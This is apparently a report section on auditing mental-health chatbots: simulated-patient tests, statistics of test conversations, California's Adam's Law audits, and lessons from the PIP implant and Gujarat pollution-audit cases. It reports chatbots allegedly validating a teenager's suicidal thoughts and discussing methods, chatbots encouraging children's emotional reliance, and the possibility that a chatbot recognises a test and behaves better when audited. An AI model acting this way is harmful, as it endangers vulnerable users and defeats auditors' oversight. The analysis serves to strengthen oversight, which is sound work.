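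### How realistic the simulated patients are

A chatbot's test score can mislead if simulated patients talk about suicide more openly than real ones. *The Average Patient* (2026) compares how simulated and real people fill in a depression questionnaire. Among real respondents with high scores, about 42% reported suicidal thoughts. When GPT-4o-mini played severely depressed patients from a one-line description, all of them reported such thoughts. When the model was first shown five real questionnaires, 86% still did. Filling in a form is different from chatting, but a simulated patient that always admits to suicidal thoughts would make the test too easy.

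In Bentley and colleagues' study, each simulated user's profile specified how openly they should talk about suicidal thoughts, but the clinicians' impression of this openness matched the profile in only 36.5% of ratings. The clinicians found the simulated users mostly realistic as people with mental health problems, but only somewhat realistic in how they wrote, partly because they repeated themselves. The team has since changed the simulation to reduce the repetition.

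Chatbots have more trouble with hints than with plain statements, so test results depend on how openly the simulated patients talk. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes a test of six major models by the company Mpathic, using 300 role plays designed by 50 clinicians. The models handled explicit suicide risk better than unclear cases. Suppose a chatbot fails in 1% of conversations with users who state their intention plainly and in 10% of those with users who only hint at it. If 90% of the simulated patients speak plainly but only half of real users do, the chatbot will fail in 1.9% of test conversations and 5.5% of real ones.

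Weilnhammer and colleagues' simulated users deliberately tried to provoke bad replies, which few real users do, so their scores probably overstate how often ordinary conversations go wrong. The simulations are more useful for finding out how a chatbot fails than for estimating how often it does.

Researchers can choose the simulator more carefully. For *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test with teenage users, clinicians compared conversations from several simulators without knowing which model had produced which, and the team used the simulator that sounded most like a teenager. Belli and colleagues see a difficulty with such ratings, because clinicians mostly know how people talk in therapy, and people are usually much more direct with a chatbot.

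Real conversations are a better standard of comparison. OpenAI and Anthropic searched their users' chats and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, which it used to make its simulated users more realistic. An auditor could also run the same judge on a random sample of real conversations, since VERA-MH's scoring works on existing transcripts. If 40% of real users at risk only hint at it, the auditor could give hints the same weight in the test. The company would have to provide the sample, so the auditor would need to check that the company hadn't left out the worst conversations.

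### Working towards a public test

Spring Health has used VERA-MH to test its own chatbot, which helps people prepare for a first therapy session. *How We Measured the Safety of our Mental Health AI*, which Mathew wrote for the company, reports that the chatbot first scored 76 out of 100. The test showed that it offered users too little support between detecting a risk and handing them over to a clinician. The company improved that step, and the score rose to 82.

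This may well have made the product safer. But the company that paid for the test also ran it on its own product, used it to decide what to improve and advertised the new score. VERA-MH generates new conversations each time, so a chatbot can't simply memorise the right replies. However, the 100 profiles are public and stay the same, and Belli and colleagues warn that a developer could tune a chatbot to them, or publish only its best results if nobody independent checks the version and settings.

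Hidden profiles would help an auditor tell whether a chatbot has improved in general or only on the public profiles. Suppose the auditor keeps 100 comparable profiles secret and tests both versions of the product on them. If the score rises by six points there too, the improvement is probably general. If it rises by one point, most of the gain on the public profiles came from developing the chatbot to do well on them. The auditor would have to replace the secret profiles regularly, because a developer that runs the chatbot on its own servers can read every message the simulated patients send.

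Bentley and colleagues warn against using VERA-MH as "a comprehensive certification" or as a replacement for human oversight. But *VERA-MH Findings Highlight Gaps in How AI Chatbots Respond to Suicidal Ideation* (2026), published by Spring Health, the company they work for, asks employers and policymakers to require the test when they decide on AI products. Requiring the test does not have to mean treating it as a certification, but a buyer who sees "82 out of 100" may take it as one. The test covers only suicide risk in English-speaking adults, and it does not check whether a clinician responds when the chatbot hands a user over.

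A chatbot might also recognise a simulated patient and take more care than it would with a real person. Weilnhammer and colleagues found no conversation in which a chatbot recognised the audit, but this is weak evidence because a chatbot could recognise a test without mentioning it. The doctors in their study thought most of the simulated messages could have come from a real person, and rated only 1% as clearly artificial. But they saw each message by itself, whereas a chatbot sees the whole conversation, including any repetition.

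For a stronger check, the auditor could take real conversations, with the users' permission, have the chatbot write the next reply, and compare these replies with those it gives to similar simulated patients. If the chatbot did much better with the simulated patients, it might have detected the test, or the simulated patients might be unrealistic. In either case, the auditor should not rely on the score from the simulated patients.

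### Why 30,000 conversations can be worth 970

Suppose a developer runs 300 conversations with each of 100 profiles and reports 30,000 conversations without a harmful reply. If the conversations were independent, the upper confidence bound on the rate of harmful replies would be one in 10,000. But conversations from the same profile tend to have similar outcomes. A chatbot that misunderstands the woman who gave away her dog will probably misunderstand her again.

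Statisticians measure this with the within-profile correlation, written *ρ*. It is 0 if conversations from the same profile are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they always have the same result. With *m* conversations per profile, a total of *n* conversations contains about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. For *m* = 300 and *ρ* = 0.1, the divisor is 1 + 299 × 0.1 = 30.9, so the 30,000 conversations contain about as much information as 970 independent ones. The bound rises to about 0.31%, or one in 320.

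Running more conversations with the same profiles would hardly help. With 100 profiles and a correlation of 0.1, even an unlimited number of conversations would provide no more information than 1,000 independent ones. The developer needs more profiles that differ substantially from the existing ones. If a language model only changed the names and ages in the original 100, the new profiles would mostly repeat the old ones.

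The true correlation for rare harmful replies could be higher than 0.1. When Weilnhammer and colleagues repeated conversations with the same profile and chatbot, the scores had a correlation of 0.75. Part of that comes from differences between chatbots, so the correlation for a single chatbot is probably lower. If the correlation for rare harmful replies were 0.75, the 30,000 conversations would provide only as much information as about 133 independent ones.

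Rosebud's results also suggest strong clustering. Of the 41 models it lists, 23 failed in exactly 20%, 40% or 60% of their replies, as we would expect if each model failed one, two or three of the five messages all ten times and passed the rest. For those models, the 50 replies contain little more information than one reply to each message would.

### From a failure rate to people

Bentley and colleagues cite OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that about 1.2 million people a week indicate a suicide plan or intent in conversations with ChatGPT. If each of them has one such conversation a week, a failure rate of one in 10,000 means 120 conversations with a harmful reply every week. The table shows how many could still occur each week after a test found no failures, assuming a correlation of 0.1.

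| Test conversations | Worth this many independent ones | Upper confidence bound | Harmful conversations a week at that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 profiles, 2 each | 182 | 1.6% | 19,800 |
| 100 profiles, 300 each | 970 | 0.31% | 3,700 |
| 3,000 profiles, 10 each | 15,800 | 0.019% | 230 |
| 30,000 profiles, 1 each | 30,000 | 0.01% | 120 |

The first row is a full VERA-MH run at the recommended size. Even a perfect result would be compatible with almost 20,000 harmful conversations a week. At VERA-MH's price of roughly a dollar per conversation, the test in each of the last three rows would cost about $33,000, which a large developer could afford. Having clinicians check 30,000 profiles would cost far more, because it would take 5,000 hours at ten minutes each.

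In Liao and colleagues' study, 10% of GPT-5.5's conversations with simulated users planning suicide had five or more red flags. Applied to OpenAI's estimate of 1.2 million people, that rate would mean 120,000 conversations a week. This figure only illustrates the possible scale, because six invented Singaporean profiles do not represent ChatGPT's users and nobody checked the judge's scores against clinicians' ratings. On the other hand, OpenAI's estimate leaves out people who only hint at suicide, whom chatbots tend to handle worse.

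Not every harmful reply harms someone, and tests with simulated patients can't measure how often one does. If one harmful conversation in 100 contributed to a suicide attempt, a failure rate of one in 10,000 would mean about 60 such attempts a year among these users, and a rate of 0.31% would mean about 1,900.

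## Adam's Law: California's compulsory audit of companion chatbots

California will require independent audits of companion chatbots that children use, but it won't require anyone to measure how often those chatbots give harmful replies. Governor Newsom signed the law, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026, the same day as the ban on toys with built-in chatbots. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the signed text, which names the law Adam's Law. The law uses California's existing definition of a companion chatbot, which is broad enough to include ChatGPT as well as apps sold as friends.

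### Adam Raine and the bills of 2025

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026), the family alleges that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from turning to his family and gave him advice about methods. In a November 2025 court filing, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death and argued that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The committee still described the family's claims as allegations in July 2026.

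Both accounts of the conversations could be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line in one reply and discuss methods in another.

California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, was already before the legislature when Adam died, and Newsom signed it in October 2025. It requires companies to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027 they must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. TechNet, a technology industry group, told the committee that early versions had included third-party audits. Lawmakers removed them after companies objected to the work involved and to disclosing confidential information.

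A stricter bill, AB 1064, would have kept a companion chatbot away from children unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of, among other things, encouraging self-harm. Newsom vetoed it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026) quotes the explanation that the bill might unintentionally ban children from using these products altogether. That was a reasonable worry, because no number of passed tests can show that a language model is incapable of a bad reply. SB 1119 requires only that companies take "reasonable measures" to prevent bad behaviour.

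### When an audit is due

From 1 July 2027, a company must complete a risk assessment before it offers Californians a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. The assessment covers four kinds of harm to children: physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious intrusions on privacy, and unlawful discrimination. The company must summarise its test results and describe its methods. If it relied only on public benchmarks, it must justify running no other tests. This rule is sensible because at least one public benchmark, VERA-MH, simulates only adults. The company must then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it found.

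A chatbot must have its first independent audit by 1 January 2029, or before its first release if it is released after that date. Children could use a chatbot released in August 2027 for almost a year and a half before its first audit. Further audits follow every two years.

Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue need no audit until 2032, which probably exempts most specialised companion apps. Companies that do not allow children need no audit either, though they must determine users' ages and publish how they do it. Character.AI has announced a ban on users under 18, so its characters, which did worst in the Singaporean test, might never be audited. The age check relies mainly on a signal that parents set up on the child's device, so a child who borrows a parent's phone would look like an adult.

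The law defines a substantial modification as a new version, release or other update that "materially changes its functionality or performance". Unlike the European definitions for machines and toys, this one includes planned updates. Replacing the language model would almost certainly qualify. Rewriting one line of the standing instructions might also qualify if the replies changed enough, but the law does not specify how much change is material. The duty falls on the company that offers the chatbot to the public. If that company rents its model from a supplier, it has to find out for itself when the supplier changes the model.

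Every substantial modification requires a new risk assessment, but an extra audit is necessary only if that assessment shows an increased risk to children. The company carries out the assessment itself, and the less it tests, the less likely it is to need an audit. Suppose an update doubles the rate of harmful replies in crisis conversations from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000. If the company tests the new version with 200 simulated conversations, it has about a two-in-three chance (0.998²⁰⁰) of seeing no harmful reply. Its assessment would then show no increase, and the company could release the update without an audit. To detect the doubling reliably, it would need about 23,500 conversations with each version.

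### What the auditor has to report

The audit report must describe the company's policies for meeting each requirement of the law and explain any material departures from it. It must also describe the measures the company took against the risks it identified, and include records of tests of whether they work. The report must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including which senior staff are responsible for them and how much authority those staff have.

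Records are much better evidence for some of these duties than for others.

| Duty towards child users | What records can show | What someone would have to test |
|---|---|---|
| Refer a child at risk of suicide to a crisis service | The written protocol and who approved it | Whether the chatbot notices a hint forty minutes into a conversation |
| Respond to an imminent threat by alerting a linked parent or connecting the child to a helpline | The rule for alerts and a log of those sent | How many dangerous conversations set off no alert |
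| Limit use to one hour per session and two hours per day unless a parent changes this | The settings in the design documents | Whether a child can get round them with a second account |
| Take reasonable measures against 14 kinds of conduct, such as simulated romance and excessive flattery | The instructions, the filters and the company's own test results | How often the replies still break the rules |
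| Not sell children's personal information | Contracts and records of data transfers | Little, if the records are complete |

One of the 14 prohibitions bars a chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a child's mental health unless the chatbot is designed for that purpose and the FDA regulates it as a medical device. A company that wanted to offer children therapy by chatbot would therefore first have to satisfy the FDA's requirements for medical devices.

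The law sets no pass mark for any of these duties. A company must have its chatbot audited, but it does not need a good result before releasing it. Unlike a European notified body, the auditor cannot block a release by refusing a certificate. A bad report could still be expensive, because the state's Attorney General can use it as evidence in court.

### Could an auditor do this without talking to the chatbot?

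On the most natural reading of the law, an auditor could complete the audit without testing the chatbot. The law defines the audit as an assessment of the "internal controls, processes, and systems" necessary for compliance. It gives the auditor a right to the necessary documentation, but mentions no right to test the chatbot, use an unreleased version or read a sample of conversations. The audit report describes whether the company has established policies and followed them. Even the clause on testing requires records of past tests, all of which the company may have run itself.

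An earlier draft defined the audit more broadly, as "an audit for compliance with this chapter". A marked-up copy from CalMatters (2026) shows that lawmakers replaced that phrase with the wording about internal controls. In the same revision they deleted a general duty to ensure that a chatbot poses no unreasonable risk of harm to minors. To check compliance with that duty, an auditor would almost certainly have had to examine how the chatbot behaves.

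The law could be read as requiring more. "Systems" could include the chatbot itself, and an auditor who must report material departures from the law might have to look for them in the chatbot's replies. The law does not forbid the auditor to test the chatbot. The auditor could open an account and talk to a released chatbot, though a company that wanted to keep a new version secret could refuse early access. But a firm that does not budget for thousands of simulated conversations will be cheaper than one that does, and its report could still meet the law's requirements.

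Suppose a company has a rule that no update goes live until its head of child safety has signed off the crisis tests. An auditor of controls picks 25 updates from the past two years and checks each for a signature. If three are missing, the auditor has found a real problem that talking to the chatbot would not have revealed. But all 25 updates could be signed off even if the tests contain only plain statements such as "I want to kill myself" and the chatbot misses half of the children who hint at suicidal thoughts. An auditor of behaviour would look for those misses with simulated patients or real transcripts.

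Controls audits have a considerable advantage for a product that changes often, because a good release procedure can catch faults in future versions, while a measured failure rate applies only to the version tested. A controls audit every two years is therefore defensible, provided somebody has checked that the company's tests can find the faults. California's law requires the auditor to document those tests but sets no standard for them.

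### What evidence would show compliance with one duty

Companies must take reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of conduct, including encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. The committee cites a report in which 11% of teenagers used companion chatbots daily, so the duty concerns many children.

The auditor would first need to know what counts as encouragement. Suppose a 14-year-old writes that nobody at school likes her. The reply "You don't need them, you've got me" clearly breaks the rule, and "I'm glad you told me. Is there anyone at home you could talk to?" clearly complies. "I'm always here if you want to talk" is harder to judge, because it is kind and true, but she may read it as an invitation to come back every night. The company should have a written rule for such cases, ideally one that clinicians have tested on real replies to see whether they agree.

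The audit would next cover the company's measures, which might include an instruction to mention friends and family, training on better replies, and a filter for phrases like "you've got me". Records can show when the company introduced them and whether they apply to every child's account. An auditor of controls could end the checks there and attach the company's test results to the report.

To find out whether the measures work, an auditor has to compare the chatbot's behaviour with and without them. Suppose the auditor simulates 1,000 different teenagers, who each have one long conversation with each version. The chatbot encourages reliance in 120 conversations without the measures and in 30 with them. The measures have cut the rate from 12% to 3%, and the upper confidence bound on the lower rate is about 4%. If 200,000 Californian children each have one such conversation a week, a 3% rate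 still means that the chatbot encourages reliance in 6,000 conversations a week. As with household robots, the test also needs harmless cases, because otherwise a chatbot that answered every sad message with a list of telephone numbers would pass.

Auditors can't determine from the tests whether a fall from 12% to 3% counts as "reasonable measures", because that is a legal question. A court might consider what competitors achieve or what a further reduction would cost. The duty also doesn't cover reliance itself, so a company could comply even if a child came to depend on its chatbot, as long as the chatbot never encouraged it. To detect such dependence, the auditor would need to follow real users for months.

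### The auditor's independence and signature

Adam's Law will probably never require the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury, although its official digest mentions that requirement. The requirement would make a knowingly false certification a crime. The signed text contains two versions of the section on audits, and the one with the perjury clause takes effect only if AB 1405, a separate bill on AI auditors, does not. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that Newsom signed AB 1405 on 9 September, a day before Adam's Law. AB 1405 should take effect on 1 January 2027, in time for the version without the perjury clause to apply.

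Under AB 1405 (text in CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026), the auditor signs a statement that the audit followed that law's requirements, which is a weaker promise than certifying the results. AB 1405 is an improvement in other respects, because the auditor must describe the audit's limits, including anything within its scope that went unexamined and any important gaps in access. An auditor who never talked to the chatbot might therefore have to disclose that.

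The independence rules bar auditors from having a financial or business interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their judgement, and from auditing systems they helped to build. Anyone who was responsible for the audit's subject matter as an employee of the company in the previous 12 months may not work on the audit, and nobody working on it may negotiate for a job at the company while it is under way. An earlier draft would also have barred the auditor from taking a job there for 12 months afterwards. The company still chooses and pays the auditor, and researchers have tested this arrangement in an experiment with factory inspections in Gujarat.

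Licensed accountants can satisfy most of these rules by following their own profession's standards. That makes sense for independence, which accountants have long had to demonstrate, and for auditing controls, which they know how to do. It is less clear that they could tell from a conversation that a 15-year-old is suicidal. Their standards require competence, so an accounting firm would presumably have to hire clinicians.

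AB 1405's rules on independence and reporting apply to registered auditors, and registration becomes compulsory on 1 January 2029. Most existing chatbots need their first audit by that same day, so auditors will do much of the work in 2028. If the state opens the register only at the deadline, firms that these rules do not yet bind could carry out the first audits. Adam's Law would still require an "independent third-party auditor", but the version of its audit section that explains independence will probably not apply.

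### Who sees the result

The auditor gives the full report to the company. Within 30 business days the company sends the Attorney General a summary, and one of its officers attests that the summary is accurate, though not under penalty of perjury. The summary must include the auditor's findings on policies, measures, controls and departures from the law, but it does not have to include the limits of the audit. Within 90 days the company must also publish a high-level summary on its website.

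A parent who reads that page will therefore see the company's summary of what an auditor wrote about the company's policies. The Attorney General can obtain the full report "for cause", with redactions for trade secrets and privacy, but may have trouble finding cause in the company's summary. Complaints could provide it, and the Attorney General must open a public channel for them by January 2028. Audit reports that the Attorney General receives are confidential. The law does not settle whether a family could get the company's copy during a lawsuit.

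Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A negligent violation that affected 10,000 children could cost $50 million, far more than a thorough audit. Families can sue if a child suffers actual harm because the company broke the rules on crisis response, safeguards, default settings, notices that the chatbot is an AI, or prohibited conduct. They must show serious distress if the harm is emotional. This law doesn't let them sue over a skipped or poor audit.

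A record-keeping rule may help families more than the audit does. If a company knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, it must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. Investigators could then read what the chatbot wrote, which might not be in the audit report.

### How the audit changed between drafts

The drafts that the two legislative committees analysed in April and July 2026 gave the state a much larger part in the audits.

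| | Drafts of April to July 2026 | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Every year | Every two years, and before updates shown to raise the risk |
| Rules for auditors | Written by the Attorney General | Mostly in AB 1405 |
| Full report | Sent to the Attorney General | Kept by the company unless the Attorney General has cause to request it |
| Academic researchers | Access to audit data under conditions | No access |
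| Public information | Annual report by the Attorney General | The company's own summary |

Cost may partly explain the changes. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) projected significant one-off costs for writing the rules and major annual costs for the public reports. The changes also gave an industry coalition what it wanted on three points. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), the coalition had objected to annual audits, to rules written by the Attorney General and to sharing reports with researchers.

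Some of the coalition's arguments were good. It pointed out that an audit needs clear standards, and that people who have spent their careers studying how technology affects children still disagree about the effects. "Severe" emotional harm to a "reasonable child" is hard to judge when the child may be six or seventeen. The coalition also warned that qualified auditors are scarce, and that companies under the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, have spent millions of dollars on audits that begin again as soon as they end.

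The letter's broader claim, that third-party audits generally do not advance safety, is much weaker. It contains no evidence that audited companies' products are as dangerous as those of unaudited companies. And if vague standards make audits useless, lawmakers could write a narrower standard, such as a maximum rate of harmful replies in a specified test. TechNet argues that outside audits do not necessarily produce better results than rigorous internal testing. That may be true of the best companies, but outside auditors are useful for identifying them.

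OpenAI supported AB 1405 and a companion law on organisations that verify AI, according to Xinhua, while the Business Software Alliance opposed both because national and international standards are still developing. OpenAI had also worked with Common Sense Media on a ballot measure that included audits of chatbots for children. They dropped it after child-safety and civil-society groups objected to its content and the process.

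Child-safety groups mostly supported SB 1119, but they had more success with the rules on chatbots' conduct than with the audit. Several wanted a clear ban on simulated intimacy or friendship. The signed law prohibits chatbots from expressing romantic interest or claiming a special relationship with the child, but it does not prohibit friendliness itself. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general had asked AI companies to let independent testers evaluate their systems before release and publish the findings without the company's approval. SB 1119 has no such provision, although independent testing of this kind would have answered most of the doubts about an audit based on documents.

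Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, asked lawmakers to require audits every two years and to extend the law to users of all ages. Lawmakers accepted only the first change. Covering everyone would have protected vulnerable adults and spared companies from having to find out which users are children. A company can still apply the children's protections to all its users, but one-hour sessions and no lasting memory would make that unattractive for most products.

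Privacy also limits what an auditor can learn. The best evidence of how a chatbot treats children is a random sample of their conversations, which are among the most private records a company holds. The law lets companies share children's information where this is necessary for safety or legal compliance, so a sample with names removed seems permissible. The law also lets companies restrict the auditor's access to protect privacy, for example by requiring the auditor to read the material on the company's premises and take no copies. The two sides could agree on such terms quickly, but a company with damaging transcripts could cite the same clause to keep the auditor's access as narrow as possible.

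## When auditors miss the fault: French breast implants and an experiment in Gujarat

Makers of learned safety functions in Europe and of companion chatbots in California will choose and pay their own outside auditors. Audits of AI products are too new to show how well this arrangement works, but two older cases outside AI provide better evidence. In France, an outside auditor certified a maker of breast implants for years while the company used unapproved silicone. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers changed how factories get their pollution auditors and measured the results.

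### Years of clean audits

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants in the south of France. To save money, it filled implants with an industrial gel instead of the approved medical silicone. European law required PIP to have a notified body approve and monitor its quality system, meaning its procedures for buying materials, making the implants and checking them. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a testing company based in Cologne.

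TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It did not test the implants or examine the purchase records, and PIP kept its certificate. An announced visit gives a dishonest manufacturer time to hide the cheap gel and put the approved gel on the shelf. Reading the written procedures doesn't help much either, because a company can have a rule to buy medical silicone and not follow it.

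The Republic reports that hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had received PIP's implants, and that the scandal emerged after doctors noticed the implants ruptured unusually often. The French medicines agency inspected the company in March 2010 and found the unapproved gel, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin.

Checking the purchase records would probably have exposed the fraud much earlier. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports that French judges criticised TÜV Rheinland for missing "the obvious discrepancy" between the amount of gel PIP bought from its only authorised supplier and the number of implants it made. For example, a company that makes 100,000 implants a year, each containing 300 grams of gel, needs 30 tonnes of gel. If the supplier's invoices add up to only 10 tonnes, the other 20 came from somewhere else. An auditor could do this check in an afternoon without knowing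 any chemistry, and could phone the supplier to confirm the invoices were real.

### What the auditor had to do

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman, received PIP implants in 2008 and had them removed after the fraud came to light. PIP was insolvent by then, so she sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that it would have discovered the wrong silicone if it had checked the delivery notes and invoices. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's highest court what European law required of a notified body.

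The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all steps needed to fulfil its obligations, which included making sure that the maker followed its approved quality system and deciding whether the certificate could stand.

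Under this ruling, an auditor had to act on warning signs but did not have to look in the places where PIP's warning signs were, so it could reduce its duties by looking less. The judges were interpreting the directive as it then stood, and a general duty to test everything would have made certification far more expensive. But a duty that depends on warning signs works only if the signs reach the auditor. The maker of a chatbot or robot would therefore have to send its auditor complaints and incident reports as they arrive, rather than wait for the next scheduled visit.

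The European judges also held that notified bodies exist to protect the people who use the devices, but left national law to decide when a careless notified body must compensate them. Palmer and Campbell (2017), in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, write that this sent the question of liability "firmly back to the national courts".

### Ten years of disagreement over liability

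French courts disagreed for years about whether TÜV Rheinland was to blame. In 2013 a commercial court in Toulon held the company liable to French victims whether or not PIP had deceived it, according to National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. By then, German courts had rejected every such claim they had decided. In July 2015 the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence found that TÜV Rheinland was not at fault, but France's highest court, the Cour de cassation, overturned that judgment.

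In February 2021, in another part of the litigation, the same appeal court decided the other way and held TÜV Rheinland liable. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) described this as the first time an appeal court had held the company liable over PIP. Reuters' *French court orders damages for victims of PIP breast implant scandal* (2021) reports that a Paris appeal court also found it liable in May, in a case that 2,700 women had brought. TÜV Rheinland's lawyer replied that the Paris ruling contradicted both the European judgment and a January ruling by the appeal court in Versailles, and noted that the Paris judges had rejected many of the claims.

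The Cour de cassation has since settled the matter in France, finding that TÜV Rheinland failed in its duties of "control, prudence and vigilance", as quoted in Le Quotidien du Médecin. According to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023), thirteen of the women received awards averaging €16,555 each in 2023. This was thirteen years after the inspectors found the gel.

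Liability can still change what an auditor does if the auditor expects it. Suppose a certifier has 500 clients, one of which is a fraud, and testing product samples costs €5,000 per client, or €2.5 million in all. In the February 2021 ruling, the judges ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay €3,000 each to more than 13,000 women, a total of at least €39 million. Testing would save money for a certifier that expected even a one-in-four chance of such a ruling. But one that expected to win in court, as TÜV Rheinland did in Germany, would see testing only as a cost that its competitors avoid.

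### Unannounced visits and product samples

The EU's Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 closed much of the gap PIP had used. For higher-risk devices, a notified body must now visit the maker without warning at least once every five years. It must also test a sample of devices, from the factory or the market, against the approved design.

Sampling is very effective against this kind of fraud. If a third of a company's implants contain the wrong gel, an auditor who tests ten at random has less than a 2% chance of missing it. But an auditor who tries ten conversations with a chatbot that gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 will almost certainly miss the problem. For software, an unannounced check can establish whether customers are getting the version the auditor approved. One check of a robot in a customer's factory, or of the chatbot the public uses, could be enough to catch a company that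 had swapped the model.

The visits may not last. A proposal that the European Commission published in December 2025 would largely abolish unannounced checks of production, according to *Medizinprodukte*, a July 2026 statement by TÜV-Verband about an open letter from notified bodies. Joachim Bühler, who runs TÜV-Verband, warned that defects would often go unnoticed until someone suspected a problem or was hurt. The proposal would also relax the classification rules for certain devices and end the fixed five-year cycle for renewing certificates, according to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*.

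The European Parliament's health committee voted on the reform of the EU's medical device rules on 3 December 2026. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal. TÜV-Verband, which represents testing companies including TÜV Rheinland, objected that there would be fewer independent checks and that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. TÜV-Verband admits in its statement that the reform threatens the notified bodies' income, but its warning is still reasonable because it describes fairly well what happened with PIP.

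The French judges found TÜV Rheinland negligent, not corrupt. The PIP case therefore shows that an auditor who depends on a manufacturer's fees can miss an obvious fraud, but not that the fees were the reason. Finding out whether fees affect audits requires comparing auditors paid by the client with auditors paid by someone else.

### The experiment in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court began requiring outside pollution audits of the state's dirtier factories because government inspections seemed to have failed. An auditor visits each plant in three seasons of the year, measures pollutants in its waste water and chimney smoke, and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator. The plant chooses the auditor and pays the fee.

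The rules looked fairly strict. Audit teams needed fresh approval every two years and could audit no more than 15 plants a year. A firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, and a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 to carry out, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

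*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different arrangement, which the researchers ran with the regulator at 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned about half of the plants to the new arrangement and left the others under the old one.

Each plant in the new arrangement had to accept an auditor the researchers picked at random. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, the auditors whose readings best matched the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

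Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also repeated measurements at plants under the old arrangement, whose auditors had not been told to expect this. These auditors had reported that 93% of the plants were within the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but 59% exceeded it when the colleges repeated the measurements. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings, a pattern that honest measurement would be unlikely to produce.

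| | Old arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 240 | 233 |
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Random draw |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees, from the plant | 45,000 rupees, from a central pool |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Smoke readings reported just below the limit | 73% | 39% |

The new arrangement cut false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, and they reported higher pollution where the researchers had assigned them. So the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

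About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new arrangement than at those in the old one, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. Nearly all of the drop was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator, which threatened to close, or cut off power to, most plants that exceeded a limit more than tenfold but rarely did so to plants just over it. A few extremely dirty plants under the old arrangement also strongly affected the result. With the most extreme readings capped, the drop is between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

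### Which part of the reform worked

Duflo and colleagues tested random assignment, central payment at a higher fee and repeat checks only together, so nobody can tell from the experiment how much each contributed or whether one alone would have been enough. They have better evidence on the accuracy bonus, because it started a year later. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonus began. But every plant in the new arrangement got the bonus at the same time, so the jump might have been caused by something else that changed that season.

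The parts probably depend on one another. An auditor who is paid more but never checked can keep the extra money and invent the readings as before. If the plant still chooses the auditor, a reputation for leniency still brings in business, even when the fee comes from a pool. Random assignment doesn't help much if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements. A lawmaker who copied only the cheapest part should not expect an 80% improvement.

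The results come from one industry in one state over two years. Over a longer period, the people who repeat the measurements might start colluding with the auditors. Under either arrangement, about three in ten plants filed no audit report in a given year, and the dirtiest plants may have been the most likely not to file. The reform cost about $1,300 per plant, and Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300.

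The finding about the old arrangement probably applies best to AI. Gujarat already had rules on auditors' qualifications, rotation and bans, much like those lawmakers now write for AI auditors, and auditors still falsely cleared 29% of readings.

### Applying the reform to AI auditors

A regulator could fairly easily copy this arrangement for chatbots. Suppose twenty companies each pay $500,000 a year into a pool. The regulator draws an auditor for each company from a list of qualified firms, pays each auditor a fixed $400,000, and spends the remaining $2 million on repeat checks. A company could then not dismiss its auditor for finding too many problems.

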